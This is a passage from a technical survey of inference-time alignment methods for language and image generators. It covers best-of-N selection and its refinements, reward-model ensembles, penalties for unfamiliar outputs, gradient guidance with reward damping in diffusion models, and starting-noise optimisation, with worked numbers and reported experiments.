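If one of the draws has an absurdly high score, like the faulty sentence in the earlier example, softening does little to prevent its selection. Using percentiles instead of raw scores avoids this problem. Khalaf and colleagues also propose a simpler method, best-of-Poisson, which runs best-of-N with a random N equal to one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution. It stays within 0.007 nats of the distribution tilted by percentile at the same average percentile. Its only setting still needs tuning, because best-of-Poisson over-optimises when the average N is too large.

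### Allowing for the proxy's average error

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, asked how well any selection method can do when the reward model is accurate on average over the generator's ordinary outputs. As Sriraman and Block (2026) describe the setting in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, the reward model has a small mean squared error on those outputs, and a method's regret is how far its average true reward falls below that of a comparator, some better distribution of outputs. The comparator must have a small χ² divergence from the generator. This divergence is the average, over the generator's outputs, of (r − 1)², where r is the ratio of the comparator's density to the generator's. This coverage condition requires the generator to produce the comparator's outputs reasonably often.

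The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows why squared error and χ² divergence go together. If w is the density ratio after optimisation and X is the proxy's error, the average error of the selected outputs is at most

√(average of w²) × √(average of X²)

with both averages taken over the generator's ordinary outputs. For best-of-N, the average of w² is N²/(2N − 1), or about N/2. Suppose the root-mean-square error is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The proxy can then overstate the true reward by at most 0.08 on average under best-of-4 and by 0.28 under best-of-64. Under best-of-1,000 the limit is 1.12, which is no limit at all. As N grows, good average accuracy on ordinary outputs guarantees less and less.

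A small fault in the proxy is enough to cause over-optimisation. Suppose 99.9% of outputs have correct proxy scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the other 0.1% have a proxy score of 1 but a true reward of 0. The proxy's root-mean-square error is only 0.03. The average true reward peaks at 0.94 when N is 31. When N is 1,000, best-of-N returns a faulty output 63% of the time, and the average true reward is 0.37.

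Huang and colleagues' pessimistic algorithm maximises the average proxy reward minus a penalty on the χ² divergence. The solution has the density ratio

w(x) = max(0, r(x) − c) / γ

where γ sets the strength of the penalty and the cutoff c makes the probabilities add up to one. The algorithm discards outputs that score below c. Above c, the weight grows in a straight line, where reward tilting would make it grow exponentially. To sample from this distribution, the algorithm draws many outputs and accepts or rejects them at random according to w. The largest possible density ratio depends on γ and not on N, so extra draws make the sampling more exact without strengthening the optimisation. The method counts as pessimistic because the penalty grows with the harm that an error of a given average size could do.

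In the example, a cutoff of 0.9 corresponds to a γ of about 0.005 and a largest density ratio of about 20. The algorithm then returns a faulty output 2% of the time and averages 0.95, however many draws it makes. This is only slightly better than best-of-N sampling with the best N, but the algorithm's performance does not collapse when N is too large. Choosing γ well still requires knowing roughly how large the proxy's errors are.

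Huang and colleagues prove that their pessimistic algorithm is optimal for this goal and that plain best-of-N is not, even with the best N. In practice, however, Sriraman and Block report that well-tuned best-of-N mostly matched or beat the pessimistic algorithm in quality or in the number of samples needed. Block co-wrote both papers.

### When win rate is the goal

Sriraman and Block reach the opposite conclusion about best-of-N by changing the goal from average true reward to win rate, the chance that the chosen output is truly better than a fresh draw from the generator. Win rate doesn't depend on how much better the output is. Suppose one output in 1,000 has a true reward of 100 and the rest lie between 0 and 1. A method that raises the chance of returning the exceptional output by 5 percentage points gains about 5 points of average reward, but at most 5 percentage points of win rate.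 The proof that best-of-N is suboptimal relies on rare outputs of this kind, whose rewards are large enough to shift the average but have little effect on win rate. When answers are either right or wrong, the two goals coincide, and Huang and colleagues had already found that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal.

Sriraman and Block also change how they measure the proxy's error and the generator's coverage. Their error ε is the chance that the proxy and the true reward disagree about which of two ordinary outputs is better, with ties counting half. For coverage, they measure how much of the comparator's probability exceeds M times the generator's, and write this excess as E_M. Up to constants and a logarithmic factor, the regret of best-of-N is at most

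N ε + E_N

The term N ε bounds the harm from over-optimisation, since selection can make a disagreement at most N times as common. E_N is the loss from drawing too few samples to find outputs as good as the comparator's. Sriraman and Block prove that in the worst case no method using the same samples and scores can do better than the smallest value of this sum, so best-of-N with the right N is essentially optimal.

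The right N still depends on ε and on coverage, and a larger N still leads to over-optimisation. Sriraman and Block propose drawing N outputs and returning a random one from the top N/M. With M = 20, the method returns a random output from the top 5%. Its density ratio stays at most about 20, so it becomes steadily more exact as N grows. In the example with 0.1% faulty outputs, it returns a faulty one 2% of the time and averages 0.96. It is simpler than the χ² method, whose win-rate regret they show can be larger by any chosen factor. They expect best-of-N to remain the usual choice, though, because M needs tuning just as N does.

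Whether to aim for a high win rate or a high average reward depends on the task. Sriraman and Block argue that reward models learn from comparisons, so the size of a true reward may have no clear meaning. But when some bad answers are far worse than others, a win rate doesn't capture the difference, and they show that a small ε doesn't guarantee a high average reward. Their guarantee is also weak for ordinary reward models. If a proxy misorders one pair in five, N ε reaches 1 at N = 5, which is already the most a win rate can fall.

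### Lowering the score of unfamiliar outputs

The methods above limit selection equally for all outputs. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) instead proposes lowering the scores of individual outputs that look unlike the generator's usual ones. The method, called caution, adapts curiosity, a reinforcement learning technique that gives a program a bonus for reaching situations where its predictions fail. Caution replaces the bonus with a penalty.

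1. The generator answers a set of training prompts, with no labels needed.
2. The reward model reads each answer, and the program records its hidden state, the list of numbers that it computes at a chosen layer.
3. A small predictor network learns to reproduce these hidden states.
4. For each new candidate answer, the program subtracts a multiple of the predictor's squared error from the proxy reward, then selects the answer with the highest result.

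The predictor should be accurate on familiar answers and inaccurate on unfamiliar ones, where the reward model is also least reliable. The penalty takes about as much compute as the reward.

Yu and colleagues tested caution on answers from Llama 3.2 3B, using the OpenAssistant reward model as the proxy and correctness as the gold reward. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. They tested it on new GSM8K problems, the harder MATH-500, and BigBench-Hard, a varied set of mostly non-mathematical reasoning tasks. The table shows the highest accuracy at any N up to 512, then the accuracy at N = 512, in per cent.

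| Test | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both (caution) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 81.3, then 80.3 | 82.6, then 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 12.3, then 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 22.9, then 22.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |

On GSM8K, caution was 9.6 percentage points more accurate than the reward model alone at N = 512. The 15.5% gain that Yu and colleagues report is relative, and it compares caution's best result at any N with the reward model's result at N = 512. In their table, accuracy falls 1.5 points from its peak, although they describe it as rising steadily with N.

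On the other two tests, the penalty worked better without the reward model. The reward model was harmful there, and adding the penalty only reduced the harm. A user without gold labels could not have known to give the reward model less weight, or none. On GSM8K, the exact weight mattered less, and any setting that gave the penalty 60% to 80% of the total weight ended above 80% accuracy at N = 512.

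In one example, a long answer containing a mistake ranked first of 1,000 under the reward model but 996th under caution. For another problem, a short correct answer in the requested format rose from 976th to first. Some of the benefit may therefore come from favouring answers in the usual format. The predictor's size and what it learns to predict also matter. Larger predictors reproduced the hidden states more accurately but selected worse answers, apparently because they could also reproduce the states of strange answers. When the predictor learned the outputs of a random network instead, accuracy at N = 512 never exceeded 74.9%.

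Caution relies on the proxy overrating unfamiliar answers in particular. It penalises answers that are unusual because they are unusually good, and it does not protect against common faults that the proxy rewards.

### Averaging several reward models

An ensemble scores each output with several reward models and selects the output with the highest average score. If the models' errors are independent, they partly cancel. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for the reward-tilted distribution. It assumes that all rewards are bounded, that each reward model comes independently from the same training process, and that for every output the models' scores average out to the true reward. As the number of models n grows, tilting by the ensemble then gives an average true reward that approaches the one from tilting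 by the true reward itself, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

In the proof, the loss from using a proxy at a fixed λ is at most a constant times the proxy's root-mean-square error over the generator's ordinary outputs. Averaging n independent errors with mean zero divides that error by √n, so halving it takes four times as many models. The constant depends on λ because tilting multiplies the weight of an overrated output by exp(λX), where X is the error. An error of 1 multiplies the weight by 2.7 at λ = 1 and by 148 at λ = 5, so stronger optimisation can undo the benefit of a larger ensemble.

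The theorem doesn't cover best-of-N directly, but the results may carry over. In tests on summarisation and safety, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that best-of-N came close to the highest proxy reward possible at each KL divergence, for N up to 10,000. They did not compare ensembles with single reward models, but they cite two earlier studies. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) found that ensembles reduce over-optimisation, and Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) concluded that ensembles mitigate reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

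### Errors that all the reward models share

Reward models trained on the same comparisons, or built from the same language model, tend to make similar mistakes. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, calculate the effect for a choice between one correct and one wrong answer. Each reward model gives the correct answer a lead that is normally distributed, with mean 1 and standard deviation σ, and any two models' leads have correlation η. With m models, the ensemble picks the correct answer with probability

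Φ(√(m / (σ² (1 + η(m − 1)))))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. With σ = 2, a single model is right 69% of the time.

| Correlation between models | 10 models | Unlimited models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 83% | 87% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 76% |

When the reward models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, an ensemble of ten gets nearly all the benefit that ensembling can give. A few models with different weaknesses therefore help more than many similar ones.

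Giving the models different weights can help when some are better than others. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino pooled four language models on GSM8K and scored each answer by the probabilities the models gave it. They chose the weights using 200 gold-labelled problems and tested them on 1,119 others, with up to 200 draws per problem. For the three weaker generators, accuracy with the calibrated weights was 5 to 10 percentage points higher than with equal weights, and 1 to 3 points higher than with the best version of best-of-N without calibration. For the strongest generator, all these methods were within a fraction of a point of one another.

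They also tried the method with a single artificial reward model on multiple-choice science questions. When this model was right less often than random guessing, calibration gave it a negative weight, so its preference for an answer counted against that answer. Gold labels can therefore make even a bad reward model useful, but without them a user couldn't tell that its weight should be negative.

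Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave out systematic bias, which is more serious than correlated noise. Suppose every reward model adds half a point for a confident tone because the annotators liked it. Averaging removes the models' individual noise but not the half point, so a very large ensemble consistently favours confident answers. Comparing the models' scores wouldn't reveal the bias, because they all share it. Caution wouldn't lower the scores of confident answers either if the generator often produces them. HedgeTune could detect the problem, but only if its gold scores came from a source without the same bias, such as a check of correctness. If it were calibrated against a larger reward model with the same bias, it would choose too large an N.

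## Why gradient guidance overshoots during generation

Gradient guidance can fail to sample from the reward-tilted distribution even when the reward is exactly right, because practical methods estimate the correction at each step from only one or a few predicted images. If the reward levels off near its maximum, this estimate makes the guidance too strong.

### The exact correction

For a sampler that adds fresh noise as it goes, write x_t for the noisy array at time t, from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the finished image), and let

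h_t(x_t) = the average of exp(λ r) over the images that x_t can become

Exact guidance, known as a Doob h-transform, adds a multiple of the gradient of log h_t to the generator's ordinary update. *Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment* (2026) gives the underlying formula, in which the gradient of the tilted distribution's log density at every noise level equals the generator's own gradient plus the gradient of log h_t. The finished images then follow the reward-tilted distribution, provided the sampler adds enough noise during generation to make them independent of the starting noise.

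In the bicycle example, dusk has a reward of 1, daylight has a reward of 0, and λ is 2.2. If x_t is equally likely to end as either, h_t is 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 1, or about 5. A small change to the array that raises the chance of dusk to 60% raises h_t to about 5.8, so exact guidance pushes in that direction.

Programs estimate h_t by averaging exp(λ r) over k randomly drawn endings. With k = 1, the logarithm in the guidance term cancels the exponential, so the guidance is λ times the gradient of one predicted image's reward.

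Exact guidance, the gradient of log h_t, is λ times an average of the reward's gradient over the possible endings, with each ending weighted by exp(λ r), so high-reward endings count most. One-sample guidance, averaged over its random draws, weights each ending only by its ordinary probability. If the reward flattens towards its maximum, high-reward endings have gentler slopes than ordinary ones, so one-sample guidance is too strong.

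If the slope is the same everywhere, the weights make no difference. Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026) note in *Steepest Guidance* that the estimate has no bias for a linear reward and a generator with a bell-shaped distribution. By the same reasoning, one-sample guidance is too weak for a reward that gets steeper towards better images. Guidance therefore does not always overshoot, though we should expect overshooting near the top of any smooth reward.

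### Overshoot and loss of variety

Dandapanthula and Boffi calculated the size of the error for a generator whose outputs are normally distributed. In the simplest case, an output x is a single number with mean 0 and variance σ², and the reward is −(x − a)², which is highest at x = a. The results depend on c = λσ².

The reward-tilted distribution is another bell curve. Its mean lies a fraction 2c/(1 + 2c) of the way from 0 to a, and its variance is σ²/(1 + 2c). One-sample guidance also produces a bell curve, but with variance σ² exp(−2c) and a mean that lies this fraction of the way to a:

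√(πc) exp(−c) erfi(√c)

Here erfi(z) is 2/√π times the integral of exp(s²) from 0 to z. The table lists the fraction as "pull" and the variances as multiples of σ².

| c | Exact pull | One-sample pull | Exact variance | One-sample variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.08 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.28 | 0.20 | 0.018 |
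| 5 | 0.91 | 1.16 | 0.09 | 0.00005 |

With weak guidance, the two methods nearly agree. At c = 2, the exact mean is 80% of the way to the reward's maximum, while one-sample guidance goes 28% past the maximum and has less than a tenth of the correct variance. The overshoot is largest near c = 2.3 and shrinks as c increases further, but the variance keeps falling exponentially.

Suppose σ = 1, λ = 2 and a = 2. The reward-tilted distribution then has an average reward of −0.36 and a KL divergence of 1.7 nats from the generator. One-sample guidance has an only slightly higher average reward, −0.33, but a divergence of 4.8 nats. An exact tilt with a larger λ could reach an average reward of about −0.001 at that divergence. If a is 5 instead of 2, one-sample guidance overshoots so far that its average reward is lower than the exact tilt's, at −2.0 compared with −1.2.

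The mean can pass the maximum because Dandapanthula and Boffi's sampler moves each array along a deterministic path and uses random endings only to estimate h_t, and the average of those endings differs from where the path leads. With σ = 1, if the generator's own flow would carry an array from t = 0.5 to exactly 2, the array's possible endings average only 1.41. One-sample guidance therefore keeps pushing the array as if it would fall short of the target. Exact guidance uses the same average but pushes less strongly while the ending is uncertain.

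The guidance method in *How to Guide Your Flow* avoids this mistake by measuring the reward where the deterministic path would end. Dandapanthula and Boffi find that its pull is 1 − exp(−πλσ), which never exceeds 1. But the variance it leaves is σ² exp(−2πλσ). For σ = 1 and λ = 2, that is only 0.0000035, even smaller than with one-sample guidance. Stopping at the maximum therefore does not preserve variety. If the generator's variance is above π², or about 9.9, this method leaves more variety than one-sample guidance.

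### Why extra samples help slowly

Drawing more endings at each step makes the estimate of h_t more accurate, and the estimate becomes exact as the number of endings, k, goes to infinity, but the improvement can be very slow. In the bell-curve case, each ending is the average ending plus a normally distributed deviation. Guidance from k samples gives the better endings more weight, but a weighted average can't be higher than the highest of the k draws, which is on average at most √(2 log k) standard deviations above the mean.

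Suppose that the average ending is 5 standard deviations from a, and that the remaining variance of the endings is 2/λ. Exact weighting then moves the average four fifths of the way to a, or 4 standard deviations. For the k-sample estimate to move it that far, √(2 log k) must be at least 4, which requires about 3,000 samples at that step. If the average ending is 10 standard deviations away, the same fraction requires about 80 trillion samples. With eight samples, the estimate can move the average at most about 2 standard deviations.

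From this argument, Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that using k samples instead of one changes where each path ends by at most a constant times √(log k). The constant doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, but it does depend on λ and the generator's variance, and it can be large. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a useful gain from a few samples when the error is small, but it does show that correcting a large error with extra samples takes a lot of computation. In their tests with FLUX.1, a guided image took 11 to 23 seconds with one sample per step and 37 to 76 seconds with eight.

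The REINFORCE estimate needs only the reward's value at each ending and the gradient of the ending's log-probability, so it works with rewards that aren't differentiable. But Takakura and colleagues found that it has a large bias even in the linear case, where one-sample gradient guidance has none.

Steepest guidance, Takakura and colleagues' method, follows the gradient of the average reward over the possible endings. The formula has no logarithm, so a program can estimate the gradient without bias from any number of samples. But one-sample gradient guidance already points in this direction on average, so an unbiased estimate of this gradient isn't an unbiased estimate of the correction that leads to the reward-tilted distribution. Takakura and colleagues aim instead for the largest improvement in reward at each moment. They prove convergence to the best overall distribution only for a regularised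 version and under further assumptions.

### Choosing between kinds of image

So far the generator has had a single cluster of outputs, or mode. An image generator has many, such as daylight and dusk pictures for the bicycle prompt. Reward tilting should change how often each mode appears, but guidance from a few samples often can't do this.

In the bicycle example, suppose the program predicts a daylight picture. A tiny change to the noise leaves the picture in daylight, so the reward stays at 0 and its gradient is zero. The gradient is also zero for a predicted dusk picture. Exact guidance would respond to the change in the probability of dusk, but the gradient of a single picture's reward doesn't measure that change.

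Dandapanthula and Boffi turn this into a theorem. Their generator has two equally likely bell-shaped modes, one centred on a positive number and the other on its negative, and outputs below zero lose R points of reward. The probability of a good output, meaning one that isn't below zero, is

- 1/(1 + exp(−λR)) under the reward-tilted distribution;
- 1/2 under guidance, with any finite number of samples per step;
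- 1 − 2^(−n) under best-of-n applied to n independent guided runs.

Guidance contributes nothing to the third result because its gradient is zero. Each run is an ordinary draw from the generator, so the improvement comes entirely from selection. A simulation with λR = 5 agreed with the theorem: guidance produced a sample from the good mode 50.2% of the time, compared with 93.1% for best-of-4 and 99.6% for best-of-8.

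Best-of-n can also overshoot the reward-tilted distribution. In the bicycle example, that distribution contains 90% dusk pictures. Best-of-3 returns dusk 87.5% of the time, and best-of-4 93.8%. By best-of-10, fewer than one picture in a thousand shows daylight. The formula for the dusk share, 1 − 2^(−n), does not contain λ or R, so best-of-n chooses dusk just as often when dusk is only slightly preferable. Choosing n to match the tilted shares therefore requires knowing the size of the reward difference.

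Gradient guidance works worst when the reward has no slope. When Dandapanthula and Boffi replaced the step with a smooth bump centred in the positive half, guidance sent more paths to the positive mode, and best-of-n increased the share further. With smooth rewards, guidance therefore has some influence over which mode an image ends in. But a single ending usually belongs to the mode the array is already heading for, so a distant mode has little effect on the gradient, however high its reward.

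They also tested a two-dimensional generator that samples points uniformly from the 18 filled squares of a checkerboard. The reward was a smooth bump near the centre, with λ = 10. The table gives the sum of the variances in the two directions for 5,000 points per method.

| Method | Total variance |
|---|---|
| Exact reward tilt | 0.457 |
| Guidance, one sample per step | 1.930 |
| Guidance, eight samples per step | 1.397 |

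Here the guided points were too spread out because many of them stayed in squares far from the reward's peak. Total variance is therefore a poor test for overshooting when a generator has several modes, since a method can return points that are too similar within each square while using far too many squares.

### Reward damping

For the bell-curve generator, let v_t be the variance of the finished outputs that x_t could still become. The average one-sample correction is 1 + 2λv_t times the exact correction. This factor comes from the weights exp(λ r) in the exact correction, which divide the distance between the mean of these outputs and a by 1 + 2λv_t.

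The error therefore disappears if we replace λ at each step by

λ_t = λ / (1 + 2λ v_t)

where

v_t = σ² (1 − t)² / ((1 − t)² + t² σ²)

The second formula gives the variance that remains in a normally distributed output after we observe it mixed with normally distributed noise. Dandapanthula and Boffi call this schedule reward damping. With σ = 1 and λ = 2, λ_t starts at 0.4, reaches 0.67 at t = 0.5 and 1.43 at t = 0.75, and ends at 2. Guidance is weak while the final image is uncertain and reaches full strength as the image becomes fixed. The schedule takes almost no extra computation.

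A smaller constant λ doesn't have the same effect. In the c = 2 example, cutting λ to 29% of its value would give the correct pull of 0.80, but the variance would be 0.31σ² instead of 0.20σ². Cutting it to 40% would give the correct variance, but a pull of 0.97.

Damping is exact only when the output distribution is a bell curve with the same variance in every direction and the reward falls with squared distance. In simulations with other distributions, such as two modes of unequal size, Dandapanthula and Boffi found that damping brought the spread of samples closer to the exact tilt. With a reward that had two separate peaks, it only partly corrected the crowding. It also can't correct the choice between modes, since multiplying a zero gradient by a different λ still gives zero, so they suggest combining it with best-of-n.

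The analysis also assumes a sampler that adds enough noise to make the finished output independent of the starting noise. The required noise level becomes infinite as t approaches 0, so practical samplers use less. Even with the exact h_t, a sampler with less noise shifts the mean too little and leaves too much variance. This error counteracts the overshoot and may partly hide it, but Dandapanthula and Boffi show that no such sampler reproduces the tilt exactly.

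### Tests with FLUX.1

The variance in the damping formula is unknown for FLUX.1, so Dandapanthula and Boffi tuned σ by hand. They also rescaled each gradient to a fixed length, so their values of λ don't correspond to those in the theory. They generated four images per method for most prompts and show a selection.

In these images, ordinary guidance often lost part of the prompt. When the reward measured how much brighter a circle in the top right was than the rest of the picture, guidance removed the welder from the prompt. A reward for blueness washed out a fox's orange fur. With ImageReward, guidance produced a single dramatic picture instead of a split scene of a miner's life above and below ground. Damped guidance kept the welder, the orange fur and the split scene.

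These examples show that the failures occur, but not how often. They also don't isolate the estimation error, because blueness is a poor proxy for a good picture of a fox.

The settings make it hard to judge how much the schedule itself helped. Most damped runs used λ = 100 and σ = 0.1, which gives a λ_t of 33 at the start and 34 at t = 0.5. The program applied guidance at five of the 28 generation steps, beginning near the start. If all five came in the first half, most damped runs were almost the same as runs with a constant λ of about 33. The ordinary guided runs used 50 or 100, so some of the improvement may come from weaker guidance.

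The numerical results come from a different test, in which the prompt was for a diner with a neon sign reading "ECLIPSE DINER". A vision-language model was asked whether the word ECLIPSE was clearly readable in the image, and the reward was the log odds of "yes". The table shows the average probability of "yes" over 20 images per method, first for a single image and then for best-of-n.

| Method | Single image | Best-of-4 | Best-of-16 |
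|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.781 | 0.885 | 0.904 |
| Guidance, one sample | 0.626 | 0.840 | 0.901 |
| Guidance, eight samples | 0.776 | 0.881 | 0.910 |
| Damped guidance, one sample | 0.826 | 0.887 | 0.914 |

Ordinary guidance lowered the probability it was supposed to raise. Dandapanthula and Boffi describe this as reward hacking, but it looks more like a failure to optimise, because a hacked reward should be high. Overshooting the maximum could have caused it, as in the bell-curve example with a = 5, but the test doesn't establish the cause.

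For single images, the advantage of damped over ordinary guidance is well outside the reported uncertainty, but its advantage over no guidance is not. At best-of-16, the four methods are indistinguishable. Selection made a larger difference than guidance, since the best of four unguided images, which take 28 to 60 seconds to make in total, scored higher than a single image from any guided method. However, these results cover only one prompt and one reward, and an image tends either to have a readable word or to lack one.

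### Why no fast method can be exact in general

Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026) prove in *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards* that for some simple rewards, no fast algorithm can sample even approximately from the reward-tilted distribution, unless a widely held belief about computation is false. Getting a better estimate of h_t is therefore not always just a matter of finding a cleverer method.

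The proof uses the partition problem, the problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. The list 3, 1, 1, 2, 2, 1 can be split this way because 3 + 2 = 1 + 1 + 2 + 1. No known algorithm quickly solves every long list when the numbers can be very large. In the guided-generation version of the problem, the generator produces a random sign, plus or minus, for each of the d numbers in the list. The reward is −(d + 5) times the square of the sum of the signed numbers.

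A perfect split has a total of zero, so its reward is zero. Any other choice of signs has a reward of −(d + 5) or lower, and there are at most 2^d such choices. With λ = 1, their combined weight is therefore at most 2^d exp(−(d + 5)), which is less than 1/200. If a perfect split exists, a sample from the reward-tilted distribution will be a perfect split more than 99% of the time. A fast and reasonably accurate sampler would therefore solve the partition problem quickly, along with a large class of other problems that most computer scientists believe have no fast solution.

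The generator in this proof is a set of coin flips, and a diffusion network for it is easy to compute. The reward depends on only one direction in the output. All the difficulty comes from the tilt, because sampling from the tilted distribution requires finding a few good modes among 2^d.

The result concerns the worst case, and the rewards in its proof involve exponentially large numbers, so it does not show that guidance fails for ordinary images. Moitra and colleagues have not ruled out an algorithm whose running time grows only moderately with the size of those numbers, although they think one is unlikely. The same kind of reward is easy to handle with a bell-curve generator, as the exact formulas above show.

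Moitra and colleagues also identify rewards for which fast sampling is possible. For a linear reward, the sampler only has to shift the noisy array by a known amount before passing it to the network, then add a constant to the network's output. Fast sampling is also possible for rewards that grow with squared distance along a few directions. *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* (2026), by the same three researchers, extends this to any convex reward (one whose graph curves upwards) that depends on only a few directions. The running time grows exponentially with the number of those directions. A reward with a smooth peak curves downwards, so these guarantees don't cover it.

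The second paper also considers replacing KL divergence with Wasserstein distance, which measures how far samples have to move. The best distribution then comes from moving each of the generator's outputs to a nearby point where the gain in reward is worth the distance, rather than from reweighting the outputs. These moves are quick to compute when the reward is concave.

The two measures of closeness can produce very different outputs. In the paper's example, the generator has two equally likely modes, centred on −2 and 2, each with standard deviation 0.7, and the reward is −0.15(x − 2)². Tilting at λ = 1 keeps both modes and gives the one at 2 about 89% of the probability. The Wasserstein solution moves every output y to 1 + y/2. Outputs near −2 therefore end up near 0, between the modes, where the generator rarely produces anything.

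## Optimising the starting noise of an image generator

A deterministic image generator turns each array of starting noise into one image, so a search for a better image can become a search for better noise. The generator's weights stay frozen, which can seem to protect against over-optimisation:

1. Typical noise, the kind that random sampling produces, gives realistic images.
2. Optimisation keeps the noise typical.
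3. The optimised images are therefore typical of the generator.

The first premise holds for nearly all random draws, because developers train the generator on such noise. The second is false unless something enforces it. Even then, the conclusion doesn't follow, because noise can pass every practical test of typicality and still give an image that the generator would almost never produce from a random draw.

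### The basic loop

Each round of gradient-based noise optimisation generates an image, computes the gradient of its proxy reward with respect to the starting noise, and moves the noise a small step in the direction that raises the reward. This method scores only finished images, so it avoids the bias that guidance gets from scoring predicted images.

Wallace, Gokul and colleagues published an early version, DOODL, in 2023. Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024) write in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization* that DOODL starts from noise recovered by running the sampler backwards from an existing image. It then raises the image's CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches a text, or its Aesthetic Score, a learned prediction of visual appeal.

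Direct Noise Optimization, the method of Tang and colleagues, starts from random noise and adjusts both the starting array and the fresh noise that the sampler adds at each of 50 steps. This gives the optimiser about 50 times as many numbers to change, and the reward rises faster than when it changes only the starting array. Tang and colleagues prove that, for a smooth reward, every sufficiently small step raises the average proxy reward until the gradient vanishes, but their proof does not involve the true reward.

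ReNO, which Eyring, Karthik and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies the loop to one-step generators. These make an image in a single pass through the network, so each round takes much less compute. ReNO also penalises noise vectors of unusual length. In *Projected Gradient Ascent for Efficient Reward-Guided Updates with One-Step Generative Models*, Hwang and Sung (2026) consider this safeguard too weak.

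### Why the right length is not enough

SDXL-Turbo, a one-step generator, starts from an array of 16,384 independent numbers, each drawn from a standard normal distribution. The array's length (the square root of the sum of its squares) is almost always close to √16,384 = 128. The standard deviation of this length is about 0.7, so random sampling practically never gives a length as far off as 120 or 136. An obvious safeguard is to penalise lengths other than 128, or to rescale the array to 128 after every optimisation step.

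But an array of all ones also has length 128. The average of 16,384 random numbers has a standard deviation of 1/128, so this array's average of 1 is 128 standard deviations from the expected value, which is too far to ever occur by chance.

Probability density doesn't reveal the problem either. The density of standard normal noise depends only on its length, so the array of ones has the same density as any ordinary draw of length 128. An array of zeros has the highest density of all, as Tang and colleagues point out, but random sampling never produces it. Whether noise is typical depends on patterns among the numbers that neither length nor density measures.

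Tang and colleagues argue that a network trained on typical noise can make large errors on atypical noise, and that these errors produce unrealistic images. They trained a small diffusion model on points in a ring, then optimised its noise for a reward that peaked outside the ring. After 1,000 gradient steps, every sample had left the ring. They also optimised the noise of Stable Diffusion v1.5 for brightness, the average pixel value, with the prompt "black duck", and after 50 steps the duck was white.

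The ring is the clearer example. Brightness is a poor proxy for a good picture of a black duck, and the generator can draw a white duck well, so the second failure doesn't have to come from atypical noise.

### A penalty for unlikely noise

Tang and colleagues' remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward when the noise has an unlikely average or unlikely correlations.

1. Shuffle the numbers and divide them into m groups of k. The default is k = 2.
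2. Average the groups, and call the length of this average M₁. For random noise it should be near zero.
3. Check whether the numbers have variance 1 and no correlation within the groups, and call the deviation M₂.
4. Convert M₁ and M₂ into upper bounds on the probability that random noise would deviate this much.
5. Average the logarithms of both bounds over many shuffles, multiply by a chosen weight and add the result to the reward.

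The bound for the first test is

min(1, 2 exp(−m M₁² / (2k)))

though the paper prints a maximum in place of the minimum, which would prevent the bound from ever falling below 1. With 16,384 numbers in pairs, m is 8,192. Ordinary noise has an M₁ of about 0.016, which gives a bound of 1 and no penalty. For the array of ones, M₁ is √2 and the bound is 2 exp(−4,096). The array of zeros passes this first test but fails the second, with a bound of about 2 exp(−651).

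The penalty's average over all possible shuffles depends only on which numbers the array contains, not on where they are. Sorting an ordinary array from lowest to highest would therefore leave the penalty unchanged, even though random sampling almost never produces a sorted array. Hwang and Sung class this penalty among the methods that reduce correlation between neighbouring positions, but as defined, it can't detect such correlation.

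The penalty still helped in practice. Tang and colleagues used Stable Diffusion v1.5 and 1,000 random seeds to optimise brightness for prompts such as "black rabbit" and darkness for prompts such as "white chicken". With the penalty, the reward rose slightly more slowly, but the images matched their prompts better, as measured by CLIP score and a second image-text matching model. In one pair of images with almost the same brightness, the penalised image stayed closer to a black rabbit, on a bright background.

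They also optimised the Aesthetic Score while tracking two held-out reward models, HPSv2 and PickScore, which the optimiser did not use. Both were trained on human preferences between images. Without the penalty, the held-out scores fell as the Aesthetic Score rose. With the penalty, they did not fall, and the Aesthetic Score rose from 5.37 to 7.20 after three minutes per image and to 8.59 after five. Best-of-N reached 6.53 in ten minutes. The held-out models are themselves proxies, so their scores are only indirect evidence that people would like the images.

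### Projection onto noise-like arrays

With a penalty, an optimiser can still produce unusual noise if the increase in reward is large enough. Hwang and Sung instead force the noise back into a fixed set of arrays after every step. They define the set with a Fourier transform, which rewrites an array as a sum of waves. Each wave has a frequency, a magnitude and a phase, which is the position of its peaks. Random noise has roughly equal magnitudes at all frequencies, while a constant array has only frequency zero and a smooth ramp has mostly low frequencies.

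For 16,384 numbers, there are 8,192 independent magnitudes. Hwang and Sung divide them into blocks of 16 neighbouring frequencies and require every block to match the averages for random noise:

- the magnitudes add up to 8√π, or about 14.2;
- their squares add up to 16.

To find the nearest array that meets these conditions, the program shifts all the magnitudes in a block by the same amount, sets any negative results to zero and rescales the rest. It then reverses the transform, keeping the original phases. It applies this projection to the gradient before each step and to the noise after each step. With FLUX, the projection took 0.04% of the running time.

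The projection hardly changes ordinary noise. Among a million random arrays, the lowest cosine similarity between an array and its projection was 0.988, where 1 means the same direction. But the conditions exclude the array of ones, because no magnitude can exceed 2.68, which keeps the average of the 16,384 numbers below about 0.03.

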